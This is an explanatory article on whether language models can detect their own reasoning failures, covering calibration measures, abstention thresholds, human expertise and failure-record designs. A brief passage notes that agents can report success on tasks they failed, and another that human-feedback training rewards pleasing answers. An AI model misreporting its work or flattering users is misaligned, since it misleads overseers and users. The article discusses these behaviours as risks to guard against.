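# Can Language Models Be Made to Know When Their Reasoning Fails? Verification Tests and Records of Past Failures

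## What would it mean for a language model to know its reasoning has failed?

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking and adjust it in response. The psychologist John Flavell published an influential account of human metacognition in 1979, and since about 2023 a growing number of AI researchers have asked whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have anything like it. This matters because a language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Someone who relies on a model for code or a medical summary would benefit greatly from a warning on every wrong answer and no others.

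Human experts often have some warning that their reasoning has failed, because they test their work and remember the kinds of problem they have got wrong before. One proposal would have a language model do the same, by running verification tests on its answers and consulting a record of its past failures. To judge the proposal, we need to define what "knowing" could mean for a program and find a way to measure it.

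### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the string so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program builds the answer one token at a time by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the string and running the model again. Picking a token this way is called sampling. Its main setting, the temperature, controls how varied the picks are. At temperature 1, the program picks each token with the probability the model computed, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

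Because a language model's output is sampled, the model can give different answers to the same question. If it solves an arithmetic problem twenty times, eighteen runs may end in one number and two in another. Output consistency is the degree to which the answers concentrate on a single option. High consistency often indicates a correct answer, but eighteen runs can also agree on a wrong number. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high confidence. These errors are the most serious concern for any method meant to help a model recognize its own failures.

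Most current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in many written steps. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that turn out well. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credit this training with record results on many benchmarks, but warn that the same models are prone to confident, plausible answers that are wrong.

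A trace can contain a false step and still reach the right answer, or look orderly and reach a wrong one. But final answers are much easier to mark than steps, so most experiments count reasoning as failed when the final answer is wrong. The measures below use the same definition.

### Monitoring and control

A language model knows its reasoning has failed, in the sense used here, when it gives some signal that differs between its right and wrong answers and that signal changes what happens next. Both conditions are about how the model behaves, and neither requires it to be conscious.

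Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished monitoring from control in human memory in 1990. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, restate their theory as an algorithm with two levels. The object level does the thinking, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta level supervises it. Monitoring is the information that passes up to the meta level, such as how close the name is. Control is the decision that passes back down, such as whether to keep searching or give up. Only the meta level has a model of the other level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for describing the cognitive abilities of AI systems, keeps the same division and lists noticing an error under monitoring and correcting it under control.

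A model can have one of these abilities without the other. It might write a doubt into its trace and then give the answer anyway. Or it might revise its answers constantly without any signal of which ones need it, making as many wrong as it corrects. Measuring accuracy after revision is not enough to tell which of these is happening. The term "metacognition" does not help much either. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that researchers often apply the term to any set-up in which a model reflects on its output and revises it, with only a loose link to what psychologists mean.

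### The proposal as a loop

Put together, the proposal runs as follows.

1. The model samples an answer, usually with a reasoning trace.
2. A verification test examines the answer or some step in it. The model may do this itself by rereading its work, or something outside the model may do it: a program that runs the code, a proof checker, a second model.
3. The system compares the task with a failure record, a stored history of the model's past attempts marked right or wrong, and looks for similar tasks.
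4. From the test and the record it estimates the chance that the answer is right. It then gives the answer, tries again, or abstains, which means declining to answer or handing the question to someone else.
5. When the true outcome becomes known, the record gains an entry.

Suppose a user asks for the number of working days between two dates and the model answers 43. If a ten-line program gets 44, the system should try again. If no program is available, the record may still show that the model got twelve of twenty similar date questions wrong, which is a reason to hand the question over. The record shows how reliable the model has been on questions of this kind, but only the program tests this particular answer.

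It is debatable whether the lookup should come before or after generation. Oh and Gobet object to the usual practice of generating first and checking afterwards, because models that commit early to a poor approach seldom recover. They cite a resulting accuracy loss of roughly 20%. In their own scheme, monitoring comes before generation: the system retrieves what it knows about the task, possible strategies and its own past performance, chooses an approach, and updates that knowledge after checking the result. They offer no experiments. They also note that Flavell's theory does not specify how unsuccessful attempts refine a thinker's self-knowledge or where the memory of those attempts is stored, a gap that a failure record would fill. They suggest that a system with such a memory could recognise from repeated failures that a task is beyond it and stop.

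A record of past failures is only as reliable as its marks of which tasks succeeded and which failed. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools, can report success on a task it failed. The software in *Learning by Doing* (2026) therefore stores the outcome an agent reports separately from any verification of it. The system labels any verification the agent submits as self-reported, however strong the agent claims it is. Stronger labels have to come from registered tools, outside systems such as test suites, or people with permission to verify. Without some rule like this, a failure record becomes a record of what the model believed about its own performance, which may be wrong.

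### Who has proposed it

The idea has more than one source. Marvin Minsky's *Negative Expertise* (1994) gave an early version of the motive. It suggested that much of what experts learn is what not to do, and that this knowledge is hard to study because it never appears in behaviour. The LessWrong post *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* argues for the testing half of the idea but does not propose a record of past failures. It argues that models lack the largely automatic skills people use to catch their own errors, and that much of the skill lies in remembering to double-check at the right moment.

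*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a position paper with a much larger agenda, comes closest to describing how verification tests and records of past failures would work together. Yang wants each agent to model its own competence separately for each family of tasks. The simplest version counts successes and failures. If an agent starts with one of each and then gets 13 tasks right and 27 wrong, its estimated success rate is 14/42, or one third. Only verified outcomes count, and each is weighted by how similar the past task is to the current one and how reliable the grader was. The agent considers this history alongside its stated confidence, the consistency of its repeated answers and the results of external tests, and it can choose to abstain. Yang reports no implementation, so there is no evidence for or against the design.

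*Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this for agents that answer hard questions by searching repeatedly. After each search, the system measures how much the retrieved documents diverge and how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A straight line fitted to past successful steps predicts the second number from the first. When a step falls more than two standard deviations above or below the line, the system retrieves the two most similar successes and the two most similar failures from its record. A critic model reads them, decides whether something has gone wrong and writes a correction for the agent.

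A test that takes little compute determines when the agent consults the record. Both hesitation and unusual confidence despite muddled evidence count as warnings. But the agent cannot abstain. The record's labels are also coarse, because every step of a failed search is recorded as a failure, even the steps that were sound.

Other groups use past outcomes for only part of this task. The method in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a pool of earlier rechecks to predict when a new one would be wasted, and skips it. This cut the amount of text generated by up to 20.3% without loss of accuracy. In *MetaCogAgent* (2026), specialised agents pass tasks to one another using profiles of what each does well. They handed over 218 of 700 tasks, including 10.5% of the easy ones and 41.5% of the hard ones.

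### Measuring whether confidence means anything

All of these systems need a number for how likely an answer is to be right. One can get it by asking the model for a percentage, reading the probabilities it gives to its answer tokens, or sampling repeatedly and measuring how consistent the answers are. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of models built by the company Anthropic, added two more methods. For P(True), the researchers showed a model a proposed answer and took the probability it gave to the answer being true. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They cautioned that a model that does well at P(IK) may have learned only how hard questions are in general, and nothing specific about itself.

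Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways, whatever its origin. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If calibration is perfect, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

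ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |share right − average confidence|

A score of zero is perfect. Researchers choose how to group the answers, and Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups of equal size. If a group contains both overconfident and underconfident answers, the two kinds of error can cancel out and not show up in the score.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Steyvers and Peters put GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, at 0.778 on a multiple-choice task and call the separation modest. AUROC depends only on the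 order of the confidences, so a model that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC despite very poor calibration.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence scores 0.25.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model reports p. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is lowest at p = q. A penalty equal to the plain distance |p − y| lacks this property, and training on it would teach a model to exaggerate. If the true chance were 70%, the expected penalty would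 be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Researchers call it selective prediction when a system can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

### One hundred answers, three models

Take three models that each answer the same 100 questions and each get 70 right. They differ only in the confidence they attach.

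Model A assigns 90% confidence to every answer, and Model B assigns 70%. Model C assigns 95% to 60 of its answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% to the other 40, of which 13 are right.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Model C | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

A is overconfident by 20 points throughout. B has no calibration error, but its confidence is as useless as A's for finding the 30 mistakes, because it is the same for every answer. Only C's confidence gives any information about which answers are wrong.

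C's AUROC is calculated from the 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 pairs. The two tie in another 57 × 3 + 13 × 27 = 522, and each tie counts as half, which adds 261. The AUROC is therefore 1,800 / 2,100, or 0.857.

Turning A into B is easy. Marking a batch of A's answers shows that 70% are right, so we can subtract 20 points from every confidence it reports. This removes all of the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged. Turning B into C requires a signal that varies from question to question and tracks the errors. When a study reports that a method made a model "better calibrated", the method may have done no more than make a uniform correction like the one that turns A into B.

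With selective prediction, C can answer only where its confidence is 95%, which cuts its coverage to 60% and its selective risk from 30% to 5%. B can reach 60% coverage only by dropping answers at random, so its expected risk stays at 30%.

C is still not safe, because three of its 60 answers at 95% confidence are wrong and its confidence doesn't distinguish them from the other 57. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets about one in twenty of its 95% answers wrong. Identifying the wrong ones takes more information, such as the result of an external test.

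### When to abstain

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on what a mistake costs. Score a right answer +1, a wrong answer −c and an abstention 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold rises to 75% at c = 3 and 90% at c = 9. With no penalty for mistakes, as on many exams and benchmarks, the threshold is zero and a model should always guess.

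With c = 3, A's 90% confidence always clears the threshold, so it answers everything and scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20. B's 70% never clears it, so B always abstains and scores 0. C answers its 60 confident questions and scores 57 − 3 × 3 = 48. Calibration kept B from losing points, which is useful when mistakes are heavily penalized, but all of the gain came from C's discrimination. The drawback of C's caution is that 13 of the answers it withheld were right.

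By the same arithmetic, a retry that carries a penalty of r points and raises the chance of being right to p′ has an expected score of (1 + c)p′ − c − r. It is worth making when that exceeds both the expected score for answering now and zero, the score for giving up. At c = 3, a retry that has a penalty of 0.1 and raises the chance that one of C's doubtful answers is right from 32.5% to 80% has an expected score of 0.1, barely better than giving up. Resampling without new information wouldn't produce that increase, because a fresh sample is, on average, no more likely to be right than the one before it. Yang's rule for choosing among actions generalises this comparison by multiplying each action's estimated chance of success by its value, subtracting its risk and cost, and choosing the action with the highest result.

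*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that most abstention methods use a threshold of this kind, and that low confidence does not show whether a question is ambiguous or beyond the model's ability. The model should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, but more explanation will not help with a question beyond its ability, which requires a tool or another person.

### How a test and a record combine

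The threshold needs a value for p, and this is where the two halves of the proposal meet. Let b be the share of similar past tasks that the model got right, taken from the record. Let h be the share of right answers that a test passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is right once it has passed the test is

p = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

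The table applies this to three tests that each pass 90% of correct answers, for two kinds of task with recorded success rates of 70% and 40%.

| Share of wrong answers the test passes | p if the record shows 70% | p if the record shows 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 30% | 87.5% | 67% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

A test that passes wrong answers as readily as right ones leaves p at the value the record gave. A model that rereads a confident error and approves it again is a test of this kind. A sound verifier, by contrast, never passes a wrong answer to the problem as formally stated. Any answer it passes is therefore correct for that formal problem, regardless of the record, though the formal statement may still fail to capture what the user wanted.

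The record matters most in the middle row. With a threshold of 75%, passing the same test justifies answering the familiar kind of task but not the troublesome kind. For the troublesome kind, it may be sensible to use a better test. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies this choice between accepting a weak verifier's result and using a strong verifier that takes more resources.

The calculation assumes that the test is equally reliable on both kinds of task, which may well be false, since hard problems can also be hard to check. It also leaves open how narrowly the record defines "similar". A single success rate for everything the model has done can at most turn Model A into Model B. To produce a Model C, the record has to sort new questions into groups with different success rates, such as 95% and 32.5%, before anyone has marked the answers.

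## How do human experts know when to distrust their reasoning?

Some experienced people seem to carry a mental record of past failures. An engineer, for example, may sense that something is wrong with a design before working out what it is. The proposal for language models aims to copy this ability, so we need to know when people really have it and when they only think they do.

### When intuition deserves trust

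The psychologist Gary Klein studied experts who made good decisions under pressure, while Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, ran experiments in which confident intuitions turned out to be wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue brings back a memory that supplies the answer. For this intuition to be trustworthy, the environment must offer regular cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt and unambiguous feedback.

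Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a life-threatening infection in a newborn before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that they were using a range of cues, a few of them the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders fail the first condition. If public information predicted the price of a share, the price would already reflect it, so traders have little to learn from years of practice.

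Kahneman and Klein conclude that no inner marker, including confidence, distinguishes a sound intuition from a faulty one. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but this record of failure didn't make him feel less certain about each new candidate.

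Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician's predictions that patients would develop typhoid kept coming true because he was spreading the disease himself. He felt each patient's tongue to confirm his hunch, and he didn't wash his hands. There is a similar risk when a model marks its own failure record.

Skill also varies between tasks within the same job. Auditors may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and people find it hard to see where their own skill ends. This supports Yang's idea of keeping a separate history for each family of tasks.

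### What a scored record does

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who know how much they know. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Forecasters' work is well suited to learning this skill because they make similar forecasts every day and soon find out what happened.

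Forecasters did surprisingly well even in world politics, in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 volunteers who forecast up to 199 events over two years, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. Every time a question closed, the organisers recalculated each person's Brier score, which they calculated by adding up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The forecasters averaged 0.30, whereas spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes would have scored 0.53.

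The scores also showed which forecasters to trust. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart, on average, for the rest of the tournament. The organisers moved the top performers into elite teams, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that these forecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row.

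It is harder to show that keeping score made anyone better. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of the same tournament. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. Earlier studies of overconfidence, mostly in laboratories, had found an average gap of about 9 points. An hour of training in probability and being on an online team each narrowed the gap.

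| Condition | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Everyone in the table received scores, so the tournament had no comparison group without them. People with three years' experience were no better calibrated than people with one, which counts somewhat against the idea that feedback explained their calibration. The forecasters still made confident errors. They declared complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

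Other experiments tested feedback. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Showing them how well their stated probabilities matched the outcomes improved their calibration. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave similar feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions and found that nearly all the improvement came after the first session. People had apparently learned to make a simple adjustment to their stated probabilities. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* reports that the gains lasted after feedback stopped but that extra feedback added nothing. Overall error did not clearly fall, because feedback also made the forecasts more erratic.

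This looks a lot like turning Model A into Model B. People can learn from one look at their record that they are overconfident, and adjust. There is much weaker evidence that scores teach them which of their judgements are wrong. Later experiments test the same question in language models by giving them their scored records.

A formula may also make better use of a record than a person does. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical rules, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the rules' advantage came from giving the same answer to the same case every time. By analogy, a system might do better to calculate the chance of an error from its record than to have the model read the record and form an impression.

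### Knowing what not to do

The nurses use cues to decide when to act, but Minsky was more interested in knowledge that stops people from acting or from following a certain line of thought. In his account, people look for "islands of consistency" where everyday reasoning is safe, and they also learn where those islands end. Logical paradoxes help mark these limits. For example, people learn from the liar paradox, in which someone says they are lying, that reasoning about an ordinary-looking sentence can lead to a contradiction.

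Such knowledge can help people reject a bad idea once it has occurred to them, or keep it from occurring. For example, a person who decides to leave a room doesn't consider going out the window. Minsky thought that shaping the search in advance was more efficient, and that creative problem-solvers differ from others in how few attempts they make before succeeding. Oh and Gobet's scheme similarly consults past performance before generating an answer.

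Minsky also sketched a mechanism in which the brain has two parts. The A-brain deals with the outside world, and the B-brain sees only what happens inside A. If A repeats itself, B makes it try something else, and if A gets lost in detail, B makes it take a broader view. B doesn't have to understand the subject, just as a management consultant can criticise a client's strategy without knowing the client's trade. This is appealing because one monitor could serve many subjects. But a confident error may show none of these signs, since a wrong derivation can proceed quickly and without repetition. The essay is speculative and reports no experiments.

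Minsky thought that we cannot observe this inhibitory machinery in ourselves, and that other people sometimes notice what we can't, such as which topics we avoid.

### How much people know about their own reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a stronger case against self-knowledge in 1977. In one study, passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the rightmost pair 40% of the time and the leftmost 12%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

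Nisbett and Wilson also described an experiment to observers who had not taken part and asked them what would influence someone in that situation. The observers' guesses closely resembled the participants' own reports and were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their behaviour by asking what would plausibly cause it, which an outsider from the same culture can do just as well.

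This finding is about the causes of a judgement. Knowing whether an answer is right is a different ability, which people have to some degree. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the link between people's confidence and their accuracy as modest and says that people tend to be overconfident. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders still provides a useful way to test machines, by checking whether a model predicts its own errors any better than another model that observes it.

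### Programs that stored their failures

Programs kept records of failure long before language models existed. Kristian Hammond's CHEF, from the 1980s, planned Szechwan recipes by adapting old ones. For a stir-fry of beef and broccoli, it took a stored recipe for beef and green beans and swapped the vegetable. In a simulation, the broccoli came out soggy. CHEF traced the problem to liquid that the beef released in the pan, and changed the recipe to fry the two separately. It then stored the repaired recipe along with the features that predicted the sogginess. When a later request combined chicken with snow peas, CHEF predicted the same problem and started from the repaired recipe.

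CHEF could learn from a single failure because it could explain why the failure happened. It had a simulator and rules of cause and effect for its small kitchen, and its warnings were only as reliable as those rules. A language model can also add an explanation to each entry in its failure record, but that explanation may be only a plausible story, as with the stockings.

SAT solvers keep a stricter kind of record. These programs search for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical rules, or prove that none exist. Since the 1990s, the leading solvers have turned dead ends into new rules called learned clauses. Solvers for constraint problems, in which a variable can take more than two values, can keep similar records called nogoods.

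Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann (A), Ben (B) and Carol (C). In the notation below, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

1. If Ann and Ben both come, Carol must come: ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C
2. The three cannot all come: ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C
3. Ben or Carol must come: B ∨ C

The solver guesses that A is true and then that B is true. Rule 1 now requires C to be true and rule 2 requires it to be false, so the solver has hit a dead end. To find out why, it combines the two rules. If C is true, rule 2 means that A or B must be false. If C is false, rule 1 has the same consequence. Whatever happens with Carol, then,

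¬A ∨ ¬B

The learned clause is that Ann and Ben cannot both come. The solver adds it to the rules, withdraws its guess about B and keeps A true. The new clause makes B false, rule 3 makes C true, and the host invites Ann and Carol. In a problem with thousands of variables, the same clause would stop the solver from trying Ann and Ben together again, whatever its other guesses.

The learned clause follows logically from the rules, so it can never rule out a real solution, whereas a language model's failure record gives only statistical evidence. The model that got twelve of twenty date questions wrong might have a 60% error rate on such questions, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The estimate also assumes that the next question resembles the earlier ones and that nobody has updated the model since. Rejecting all the model's answers to date questions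 because of this record would have discarded the eight that were right.

### Could explicit strategies stand in for the skill?

Seth Herd, who argued on LessWrong that language models lack experts' automatic checks, argues that deliberate strategies might partly replace them. A thought like "better double-check that logic" starts as a conscious strategy. With repetition it becomes faster and harder to notice, until the expert forgets having learned it. People therefore seldom write these thoughts down, so a model trained on text has few examples to learn from. Herd suggests supplying the strategies explicitly through prompts, training on good critiques, or a surrounding program that triggers a review at set points.

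People also use explicit strategies. In Klein's "premortem", a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and spends two minutes writing down why, so nobody has to feel uneasy first. People can badly need such a prompt even when the check is easy. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but simple addition shows that the total would then be $1.20. Yet about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave a wrong intuitive answer, as did up to 90% at less selective universities.

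The evidence that explicit strategies help language models is mixed. Herd relies on a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, which compared people thinking aloud with the reasoning traces of 18 models. The models could perform many useful reasoning moves but often failed to use them where they would have helped. Prompting the models to use them improved results on some problems and worsened results almost as often, especially for weaker models. The researchers did not try the prompts on the strongest model in the study, and models have improved a great deal since.

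One commenter argued that training on human approval rewards answers that please people, so better self-checking would reduce errors in code but do little for conversation. Herd agreed that this incentive would remain. A second commenter expected that enough reasoning training would improve the skills on its own, making explicit strategies a stopgap. A third already had an excellent mathematical assistant with no noticeable self-awareness, and suspected that machines can do without much of the metacognition that people need.

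Herd had already said in that exchange that self-awareness is only a small part of metacognition, and a model can be very good at mathematics without being able to tell when it is wrong. Herd also remarked in the comments that models integrate separate lines of thought badly and tend to accept the second result even when it is worse, which is a more serious problem for the proposal. If that is correct, a scheduled recheck will replace some right answers with wrong ones, and the strategy will help only if it corrects more answers than it ruins.

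## How well do current models judge their own answers?

Rechecking helps only if the rechecked answers are mostly wrong, so a model needs some way to tell which of its answers are doubtful. Methods for estimating a model's confidence differ a lot in how much computation and access to the model they require.

### Getting a confidence from a model

| Method | Access required | Extra work for each answer |
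|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the output tokens | None |
| P(True) | Probabilities of the output tokens | One short call |
| P(IK) | The model's weights, for training | Almost none once training is over |
| Stated percentage | Ordinary chat | A few tokens |
| Agreement among samples | Ordinary chat | One full answer per sample |
| Semantic entropy | Ordinary chat | One full answer per sample, plus comparisons of meaning |

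Measuring a model's confidence from its token probabilities takes the least extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter before the program picks one. If B has a probability of 0.83, the model's confidence in B is 83%. Outsiders can do this only when the company running the model releases the probabilities. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, could not get them for GPT-5 or any of the five Claude models in the study.

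The method works less well on free-form answers. A model can word the same answer as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of either wording is lower than the probability it gives to the answer. Reasoning causes a different problem, since Ackerman found that models in thinking mode tended to put nearly all the probability on one option, which leaves little variation to separate sure answers from unsure ones.

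P(True) avoids the wording problem because the prompt already contains the proposed answer and the model only has to choose between (A) true and (B) false.

P(IK) requires training, so Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output, called a value head, to a language model. They had the model answer each training question 30 times and trained the head to predict how often it would be right. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones supplied 20 training examples labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Because the head needs only the question, a system could use it to decide whether to attempt an answer. P(IK) measures expected success, which can differ from knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked numbers at random.

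When a chatbot is asked how confident it is in an answer, the percentage it gives is more sampled text and may not match the model's token probabilities. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a study in which the choice between a 0 to 20 and a 0 to 100 scale substantially affected how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, because models tend to give round numbers. The stated confidence is usually too high, as Barkan and colleagues found on coding tasks. Liu and colleagues describe debates between models in which both sides were so confident of winning that they could not both have been right.

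The last approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and see how far the answers agree. This needs no special access, but ten samples require about ten times the computation of one. It also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed one in 2023 under the name semantic entropy. A second model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy of the groups then measures the disagreement:

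H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of samples in each group, and H is zero when every sample means the same thing.

Suppose a model is asked ten times who the third president of the United States was, and it answers "Thomas Jefferson" four times, "Jefferson" three times, "It was Jefferson" once and "James Monroe" twice. Counting each wording as a separate answer gives four answers and an entropy of 1.85 bits, which makes the model look far more uncertain than it is. Grouping the answers by meaning leaves two, with shares of 80% and 20%, and lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits. Neither method can detect a confident error, because the entropy would be zero if all ten answers were Monroe.

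### The results of 2022

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Nearly all were plain language models that had not been trained as chatbots and did not use the long reasoning that is common now.

The researchers first tested whether the models' token probabilities matched their accuracy. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated, even on logic problems that were difficult for it. Calibration was better in larger models and when prompts included solved examples. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing the given options is apparently easier for the models than judging whether any of them is right, which a warning system would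 have to do.

A brief experiment on chatbots gave a more encouraging result. Training on human feedback had left their probabilities badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Like the adjustment that turns Model A into Model B, this change applies equally to every answer, so it does little to show which answers are wrong.

Next the researchers used P(True) to test whether models could judge answers they had written themselves. This was harder than judging options written by people. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers. The benefit was smaller for code and worked solutions to maths problems, which are closer to what people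 now mean by reasoning.

The largest model's P(True) scores still helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. However, smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge. A capable model's mistakes are more plausible, which makes its own answers harder for it to judge.

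P(IK) had the clearest limits. The researchers trained one version only on trivia questions and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. They then tested both versions on all four tasks and on school maths word problems, which were in neither version's training data.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
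|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were too low, so its Brier score was poor. On the last-word test it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Training on four tasks closed most of these gaps. On the word problems, the only real test of transfer for both versions, AUROC rose to 0.752, but the probabilities went from mostly too low to too high.

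This suggests that a record of failures on one kind of task is a poor guide to another, especially when the system needs an actual probability to compare with a threshold. The record would need labelled examples of the kind of task at hand.

### Testing confidence without asking for it

A model's statement about its confidence may only imitate how people talk about their own, because its training text contains many such statements. To avoid this problem, Ackerman borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can skip a trial when they are unsure. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and uses two games.

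In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions alone. It then sees a constructed history of a teammate's right and wrong answers to other questions. During the game, the model tries to get the highest team score by either answering each question or passing it to the teammate. A model with some sense of its own uncertainty should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong when it answered alone.

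Ackerman tested 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, on 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual ones. Each set had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. A model could do fairly well just by noticing that a question looks hard, so Ackerman removed the effect of surface clues such as subject and length and, for some models, of the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

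This left a partial correlation between being right at baseline and choosing to answer in the game, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many models scored significantly above zero and newer ones tended to score higher, but the highest score was 0.3. A model can score low because its internal signal is poor or because it ignores a good one. To separate the two, Ackerman checked whether models chose to pass on questions where their baseline token probabilities had been widely spread. The best model scored nearly 0.5 on this measure.

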